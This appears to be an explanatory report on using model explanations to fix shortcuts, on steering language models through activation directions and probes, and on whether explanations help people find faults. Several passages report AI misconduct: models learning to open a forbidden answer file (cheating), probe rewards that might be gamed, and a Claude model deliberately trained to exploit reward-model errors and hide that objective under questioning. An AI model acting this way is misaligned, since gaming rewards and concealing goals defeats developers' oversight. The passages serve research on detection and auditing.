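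Developers can turn the correction into new training data. A method called CAIPI makes several copies of the picture, randomises the marked pixels and keeps the label. In the horse example, some copies of a tagged horse would have no tag. The model with weights 1 and 2 gives such a copy only a 27% probability of being a horse, so the ordinary loss rises and training reduces the tag's weight. Developers can also turn the correction into a penalty like the one above. This avoids storing the copies and shortens training for large models, but developers must be able to compute the model's gradients.

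Few datasets come with every relevant pixel or word marked, and marking them takes a lot of work. Interactive learning saves much of this work because people correct only the faults they see. They still have to inspect explanations one at a time, and an explanation of one prediction may not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Some systems therefore let people make broader corrections. EluciDebug shows people which words an email classifier relies on and lets them change those words' weights. FIND displays the words that activate each internal feature of a text classifier, and people switch off the features that seem irrelevant.

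Wrong feedback can do lasting damage. If the expert in the horse example marked the shape instead of the tag, the penalty would favour weights of 0 and 3. The cross-entropy would still be 0.049, but the model would give a tagged car a 95% probability of being a horse. The mistake would not show up in results on the training data or on validation data with the same tags. The explanation may also be inaccurate, especially when a method such as LIME estimates it from random samples. A person may then correct a fault the model does not have.

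Even accurate marks don't always help. In Ross and colleagues' coloured images, marking everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking only the corners lowered accuracy until the network had enough data to learn the other rule, which was probably harder.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) proposes testing these methods with arbitrary and incomplete feedback, and on models that already rely heavily on a spurious feature. Teso and colleagues report that none of the methods it compared was best on every test.

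### Where explanations can enter training

The survey by Weber and colleagues sorts methods by the part of training they change, and the options include new data and penalties. Samek (2024) presents four of the survey's categories in *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, and *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) adds the model itself to the list.

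| What changes | How the explanation enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | It guides the creation of new examples or a change in the mix of old ones | Copies of a picture with the snow randomised |
| Intermediate features | It shows which activations to scale, mask or transform | Suppressing the signal of a band-aid inside a skin classifier |
| Loss | It adds a term for unwanted reliance | The penalty on input gradients |
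| Gradients | It changes the size or direction of the parameter updates | Scaling each parameter's update by its relevance |
| Model | It shows which parts to keep | Removing units that contribute little to the predictions |

Some changes to intermediate features need no retraining, but using new data or penalties does. Penalties can also apply to activations instead of inputs, and language model developers can train against a probe in the same way.

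In experiments in toy and realistic settings, Weber and colleagues found that explanations can improve a model's generalisation and reasoning. Success varies with the model, data and explanation method, so a technique that works on digits with a grey square may fail on medical images.

### Better generalisation without better explanations

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption behind these penalties. If a model generalises badly because it relies on the wrong part of an image, then moving its attributions to the right part should improve its accuracy on new data. They trained networks with expert masks, which show the relevant region of each image, and measured both the networks' attributions and their accuracy on new data.

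The first dataset was synthetic. The network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. The position had the opposite meaning in the validation and test images, so a network that relied on it got every answer wrong.

The other two datasets were chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. One collection supplied 90% of the sick patients in the training data but only 10% in the validation and test data, so recognising the source of an image helped in training and hurt afterwards. A circular mask excluded the edges of each image, because earlier models had relied on the patients' shoulders. In the other dataset, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shift involved the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Boxes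 marked the signs of disease. Each task also had a version without the shift.

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five uses of the masks:

- The *input-gradient penalty* is the method of Ross and colleagues.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- *ActDiff* penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.
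- *Adversarial training* uses a second network that tries to tell those activations apart, while the first learns to make them indistinguishable.
- *Masked training*, the control, uses only the shuffled copies, with no penalty. The test images are complete.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and an equally large set of the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the area they cover together.

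| Training | Heart AUC, shift | Heart overlap, shift | Heart AUC, no shift | Pneumonia AUC, shift | Pneumonia overlap, shift | Pneumonia AUC, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
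| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

AUC and overlap rose together on the synthetic images but not on the X-rays. ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap on that task, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Masked training had the highest AUC on the heart images but slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. The gains on the heart task were small compared with the variation between runs, while those on the pneumonia task were much larger.

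The masked networks never saw an intact shoulder during training, so they could not have learned which hospital's shoulders went with disease. Yet their saliency maps highlighted the shoulders even more than the ordinary networks' maps did. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a pattern detector learned inside the mask also responds to similar patterns outside it. Attribution in the wrong place is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a shortcut there. Attribution in the right place is also weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts, because a spurious feature can lie inside the mask. For example, differences in contrast between two hospitals' scanners would affect the whole image.

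Some of the methods may have helped because the penalties restrict what the network learns in ways that a saliency map does not show. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of settings. When Viviano and colleagues widened the search for ActDiff's settings to include much weaker penalties, the selected weight for the shifted pneumonia task was about a trillionth, and the AUC was 0.71. They suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the masks are small. But this network's learning rate, the size of each training step, was also several hundred times lower than the ordinary network's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the learning rate.

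The search also used validation data with the same shift as the test data, which many developers do not have. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation data that resembled the training data, and set the weight of every penalty to 1. On the heart task, GradMask still reached 0.74 and masked training 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff fell to 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. The researchers recommend using data from a different environment to choose the penalty's weight, which does not require knowing exactly how that environment differs.

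### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Rao (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, noted that earlier work had used few explanation methods, mostly on simple or synthetic images, and was hard to compare because the evaluations differed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, also used synthetic images, but compared several methods on the same ones. Each image showed clothing on a photographic background, with one of three clues to the type of clothing: a coloured patch in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images and was random in the shifted test.

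Two of the methods trained the network's explanations directly. One penalised attribution outside the clothing, and the other rewarded attribution maps that matched the clothing's outline. Two others used the outline to make new training images. One of these also trained the network to classify the clothing on a blank background, and the other trained it to make low-confidence predictions when the clothing was hidden.

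Acting on the explanation increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy in the shifted test by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because removing the background also removed those clues. It helped less with the tint, which also covered the clothing. Hiding the clothing rarely helped. None of the methods made much difference when the training images contained no clue.

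To check what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed them the clothing and the clue separately. Training on the clothing alone produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing, but it did not necessarily make the explanations more faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness by altering the parts of an image that the explanation ranked highest first and checking how soon the prediction changed. With backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time, the network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, but all six explanation methods scored worse on this test. Conversely, a map that highlights the coloured patch can be very faithful if the network uses the patch. A network can also keep a penalty on its explanation low while still using the clue.

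These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight by its accuracy on the shifted test images. The researchers do not rule out penalties on explanations in general. They cite work on crack detection that based the target explanation on the physical stress around the crack's tip, and suggest that such targets are more useful than an outline of the object.

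Other recent methods are designed to work without human masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a second network to produce the masks while the classifier learns. Its mathematical analysis links better masks to tighter limits on error under distribution shift. The method was more accurate than its competitors on two benchmarks that test models on images from new sources. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses attribution maps to decide which parts of an image to replace, then adds the result to the training data. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines guidance from explanations with training on deliberately altered inputs. It ranked near the top more consistently than competing methods on one of the same benchmarks, but according to the paper, noisy attributions in cluttered scenes can occasionally strengthen spurious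 correlations.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from showing the model where to look. Ross and colleagues note that penalising all input gradients can improve generalisation even without expert guidance. A good control would therefore apply the same penalty with random masks, or with a mask over the whole image. Dembinsky and colleagues used ordinary regularisation, a mild penalty on large weights, in both the guided and the unguided networks, but did not test stronger regularisation, random masks or additional ordinary images as alternatives. The two benchmark studies report gains over other specialised methods, such as SGT and SGDrop, but these comparisons cannot isolate the value of the explanation.

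Masked training in Viviano and colleagues' experiments comes closest to such a control, because it uses the same expert knowledge without penalising any explanation. It outperformed every penalty on the shifted heart images, whether or not the validation data had the same shift as the test data.

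## How are the internal features of language models used to change their behaviour?

Developers of language models look for flattery and false claims in the model's activations, because these have no fixed place in a text that an expert could mask like a coloured patch in an image. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers, the activations, for each token, and every layer adds its own values to those numbers. If a developer changes the numbers after one layer, all later layers use the changed numbers.

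### Finding a direction for a concept

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose a developer collects flattering answers, whose activations average (2.2, 2.6), and neutral answers, whose activations average (1.6, 1.8). The difference between the averages is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and gives a direction for flattery. To see how far a new activation h = (2, 1) lies along this direction, the developer multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

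A linear probe trained to separate the two groups also gives a direction, which can differ from the line between their averages. Faults in the examples affect both methods. If the flattering answers are also longer, the direction may partly represent length.

A sparse autoencoder, which works without labels, turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activation from them, using parameters A, b, D and c that it learns in training:

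f = max(0, Ah + b)

ĥ = Df + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss makes the reconstructed activation ĥ accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many readable features from a single-layer language model. But readability is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model, because sparse autoencoders can score similarly on common measures whether the network's parameters are trained or random.

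An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) note in *Features as Rewards* that the evidence of use is stronger if changing the activations along the probe's direction also changes the model's behaviour.

### Removing or adding a direction

To remove flattery from h, the developer subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

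h − (h · v)v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The reading along v is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The developer can remove the component along v at every token while the model runs, or change the parameters so that no layer can add one.

Steering usually adds a fixed multiple of the direction. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5, while subtracting 2v lowers it to 0. But the same subtraction would lower a reading of 0.5 to −1.5, pushing the model past neutral, whereas removing the direction always gives a reading of 0.

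Both operations can affect other concepts. Suppose politeness has the direction (1, 0), so its reading is the first number. Removing flattery lowers the politeness reading from 2 to 0.8, because the two directions overlap. Developers therefore have to test abilities they did not mean to change.

Developers could also prompt the model not to flatter. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. AxBench used two small Gemma 2 models from Google. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers, and another language model graded whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. An answer that failed on any of these scored zero. Prompting averaged about 0.9 out of 2, and sparse autoencoders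 averaged less than 0.2. The difference-of-averages method was better at detecting concepts than at steering.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds of request, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

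Later work narrowed these conclusions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had often steered with the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output, and choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) accepts the negative results for concepts that a developer can already name, but defends using sparse autoencoders to find unexpected ones.

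Developers may not need a trained tool to use a model's internal features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text, generally better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

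Prompting also has the advantage of working on proprietary models. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require access to a model's parameters and activations, which outsiders rarely have. A developer who has that access should still try a prompt first.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training data don't include those questions, so different ways of answering them are equally consistent with the data. Similarly, an image classifier could fit the horse photographs by recognising either the horse or the source tag.

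Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the unwanted lesson. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and a statistical method that finds the main directions of variation to look for directions in the activations that represented undesired concepts. During fine-tuning, they removed those directions with the same subtraction as in the example above. Increasing the flattery reading cannot lower the loss if the reading is always reset to 0, so training does not favour parameter changes that increase it. The method reduced malicious answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was learning, and it required no new training data.

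Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim but adds the unwanted direction during training. The developer describes a trait, such as flattery or making things up, and a language model writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

Suppose the model's flattery reading is 2, but it would predict the training answers better with a reading of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the parameters to raise the reading. If the developer adds 3v throughout training, the reading is already 5, so fine-tuning tends to change the parameters less. When the developer stops adding 3v, the reading returns to about 2. The researchers also tried subtracting the direction after training, which reduced the trait but could harm the model's general abilities. Adding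 the direction during training preserved those abilities better.

Both methods depend on finding the right direction before fine-tuning ends. If the direction captures only part of a concept, training can still use the rest.

### Using a probe's reading as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program can check the answer to a maths problem and reward the model immediately. Checking every claim in a long biography requires a person or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for the many answers that training needs. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as a cheaper way to check claims. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

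The probes first needed training data. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted almost 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65.5% of them supported and 22.9% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Gemma then had to keep, correct or withdraw each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and withdrawals. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the withdrawals were right.

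Four probes were trained on these labels. One finds claims in the text and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a withdrawal resolves the error. Whether a claim is false depends on its context, so all four are small attention networks, which are more complicated than a single direction.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model being trained writes long answers to a batch of questions.
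2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. The probes read its activations and flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses in a separate conversation. Each one keeps, corrects or withdraws the claim.
4. The original Gemma checks that each response is readable and specific. Unreadable responses lose points, and vague ones earn nothing.
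5. The frozen copy processes the remaining corrections and withdrawals, and the matching probe estimates the probability that each one resolves the error. This probability, after some adjustments, is the reward.
6. Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The adjustments give a smaller reward for withdrawing a claim than for correcting it, because withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one. Without them, the model could get a good reward by withdrawing every claim.

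Running the probes on a frozen copy prevents the model being trained from learning to produce activations that score well while its text stays wrong. Training cannot change the frozen copy, so the model can earn a higher reward only by writing different text. It could still learn to write wrong text that scores well. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this but say that more training might change the result.

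### What the training achieved

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations for the trained model combined with probes that check its text as it answers new questions, rather than the trained model alone. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 responses, the system chooses one using the probes' scores, and the model continues its answer with the correction in its text. The table gives averages per answer, calculated from the paper's results for three runs. Its net figure subtracts the false claims that the model resolved and adds the true claims that it wrongly changed.

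| Set-up | False claims written | False claims resolved | True claims changed | Net false claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original model with probes and corrections | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with probes and corrections | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model on its own makes 10% fewer false claims. It makes about as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6, so it has not simply become more cautious. Putting corrections into the text has a larger effect, because the model no longer builds on its early mistakes. With these corrections, the original model makes 31% fewer false claims, so much of the effect needs no training. Writing 32 responses instead of one adds less than two percentage points to the trained model's reduction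 in false claims.

Even the full system misses many errors. The probes catch a little over half of the false claims, and the model mishandles 42% of those they catch. Training also made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original model kept roughly 30–45% of them, whereas the trained model kept almost none, probably because training gave no reward for keeping a claim.

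As another baseline, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. For each error, they took 256 responses from the untrained model and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's ratings. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained useful information that was missing from its written ratings. The test compares ways of choosing among finished responses, so it does not show how well a model would do if it were trained with the written ratings as rewards.

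The probes were also much cheaper than checking with Gemini. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The $3,818 excludes the millions of checks Gemini had already made to label the probes' training data. A team without a reliable checker to produce those labels could not train the probes.

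Gemini also graded the final results. If Gemini tends to misjudge a certain kind of claim, the probes may have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation would count that mistake as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also found that repeated corrections occasionally made the model's text break down.

### Goodfire's interest in the result

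Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies and raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore gains if people believe that interpretability can improve models.

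The paper gives enough detail for readers to check its main claims, but Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement is more favourable. In the announcement, Goodfire reports no degradation on standard benchmarks. In the paper, most scores hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire also announced a cost of about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is less than the paper's figure for part of the rewards. Neither difference undermines the method, but a team deciding whether to use it should start from the paper's figures and look for an independent replication.

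In November 2026, Goodfire announced a related technique that uses a probe to penalise cheating. According to Booth, the company gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time, and the penalty reduced this to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and a model trained with it did so less than 1% of the time. Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. Penalising an internal pattern may also change it so that the probe no longer detects it.

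### Readable neurons and safe editing

Editing part of a model is safer when the developer knows what else that part does. Single neurons would be convenient to edit, but one neuron often seemed to have several unrelated functions, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher whose earlier work had helped to establish this view of neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was largely mistaken.

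A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which both contain. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one function and how much weight weak activations get.

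In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing it with 90%, which comes from a different model, although the tools and criteria have also changed.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a more limited claim. It found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some have several. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a developer can concentrate on a neuron's strong responses.

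Larger models still have more neurons to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

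Even a neuron with a clear effect can be hard to edit safely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking would also weaken its support for the Gospel answer. Such overlaps within a single response were rare, occurring in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so editing one or two may leave the fact in place.

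Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that readable neurons give a complete picture. IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to the Hindustan Times, he also argues that a neuron's main meaning does not show what it does in combination with others. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A developer who knows only neurons' main meanings could remove one part of a harmful behaviour and leave another way of producing it.

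Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have run into a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts without removing them, so a model that fails a test of that knowledge may still contain it.

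## Do explanations help people find faults and choose better models?

Someone has to find a fault in a model before developers can fix it by deleting bad data or editing a neuron. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people find faults by comparing people who had explanations with people who did not.

### Choosing between two models

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience for *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 42 did two tasks with image classifiers meant to detect trains and buses.

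In the first task, participants compared two models, one trained on correctly labelled photographs and the other on photographs in which every vehicle labelled as a train or bus was really a car, van or truck. They studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions, then answered three questions about which model to deploy at a station and twelve about which was more likely to classify a particular new picture correctly. In the second task, they saw one model's prediction for a picture and had to say whether blurring a large region would change the prediction.

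One group saw no explanations. The others saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two common methods, or from a synthetic "oracle" that the researchers designed to reveal the answer. In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if a model detected a train or bus, and another object if it did not, so comparing the two models' maps always revealed the right answer. Some groups saw the maps only with the examples, while others also saw them with the questions.

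| Saliency maps | Correct answers, choosing a model | Correct answers, predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

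No group differed significantly from the group without maps. The group that saw SmoothGrad maps with the questions came closest to a significant difference, and it did worse. With about six people per group, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, people who had the oracle in front of them surprisingly got a quarter of the answers wrong.

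Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. In the first task, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned that one model raised false alarms for cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real saliency maps. Knowing this directly answers only the three questions that showed cars, and the researchers suggest that some people noticed the false alarms but did not consider them important. People can therefore describe a model better without making clearly better decisions about it.

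The maps did not always improve people's descriptions. In the second task, blurring rarely changed a prediction that there was no train or bus. Of the people without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 33.3% of those with the oracle and 12.5% of those with real maps. One person with GradCAM maps concluded instead that the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. People who had maps for every question tended to read each map separately, which may have distracted them from the simpler pattern.

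### The tasks that saliency maps suit

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without explanations. Of these 47, 70.2% reported no effect on performance, 55.3% reported a benefit and 29.8% reported harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions. They also don't show how large the effects were.

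The results depended heavily on the task. Saliency maps rarely helped people, even medical experts, classify images themselves. They were more useful for judging the model, and helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or a bug.

Saliency maps can help people with one task but not with a similar one. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which people predicted a model's answers. The maps helped when the model relied on a bias and when it used a small detail to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when the model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A saliency map shows where the model found its evidence, which is useful only if the location differs between the cases that people need to tell apart.

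Maps can also make people worse at judging a model. When a map highlights a sensible part of the image, people tend to assume the prediction is correct, so they accept more of the model's errors.

Expertise might reduce these problems, but few studies have tested this. At least 61.8% of the studies in the review used laypeople, and only 5.9% used AI experts. In interviews, professional developers said saliency maps helped them form and test ideas about a model's faults. But some stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem in a few examples.

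### Faults that nobody suspects

Müller counts *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) among the studies in favour of saliency maps, but the paper itself reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers trained image classifiers on data with a planted clue, which was a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the clue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the clue, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every clue and class.

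Next, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants saw saliency maps, influential training examples, concept scores or, in the control condition, only the predictions. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes.

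None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the fault. In the informed group, only concept scores helped, and only when the clues were visible. Müller counts the study as evidence of a benefit because people who saw saliency maps were less willing to recommend the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues give more weight to the fact that these people did not clearly reject it.

Tests without human participants suggest why an unknown fault is so hard to find. When an image lacked the clue, the explanations of faulty and normal models were too similar to reveal the problem, so an engineer who checks an X-ray model on images without the hospital's tag may see nothing unusual. When an image contained the clue, attributions sometimes highlighted it even for models that did not use it, much as the X-ray networks in Viviano and colleagues' experiments appeared to rely on shoulders. The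 horse photographs were an easier case because many of them showed the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unknown spurious features, and argues that some may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains signs of a spurious feature, but people may still overlook them in practice.

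### Explanations with and without feedback

Users who find a fault may also want to correct it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a simple classifier had labelled as about hockey or baseball. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words in each email highlighted. Within each half, a third could correct the labels, a third could name the words that should matter, and a third could give no feedback. The classifier was 76.5% accurate in the first experiment and 94.4% accurate in the second.

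With the weaker model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. When asked to explain their frustration ratings, 81% of people with explanations said that the model was not good enough, compared with 26% of those without. With the better model, 80% of people with explanations said that it was good enough, compared with 65% of those without. In both experiments, explanations seem to have brought people's opinions closer to the model's real quality, although they had no significant effect on ratings of its accuracy.

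The researchers did not update the model during the experiments, but 53% of the people who could not give feedback on the weaker model expected it to correct an earlier mistake by itself.

After the first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the model. Corrected labels raised its accuracy to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Whether participants had seen explanations changed the results by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the measured improvement came from the feedback. Participants already knew which words belong to hockey and baseball, and explanations might matter more in a less familiar subject.

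An earlier study found that people corrected mistakes better with EluciDebug, the email classifier whose word weights they can adjust, than with a system that offered neither explanations nor a way to give feedback on words. Because EluciDebug offered both, the study cannot show which of the two helped.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Faults in language models can be harder to define than a tag in a photograph, because the same odd behaviour can have several causes. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a cause that Anthropic's researchers had planted. It involved reward models, which imitate human judgements to score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

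The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to hide this objective when questioned.

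Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective.

| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 10 |
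| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

An investigator prefills an answer by writing its first words and letting the model continue. Team 3 used an opening that looked like a private note about what the model should avoid mentioning. In a later test of this opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training that uses them.

Access to the training data appears to have mattered most. All three successful teams eventually found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining data. Team 3 had the model's parameters but in practice only exchanged text with the model, as Team 4 did. Unlike Team 4, it could search the training data for suspicious terms that came up. The teams also differed in size and background, so this comparison is only suggestive.

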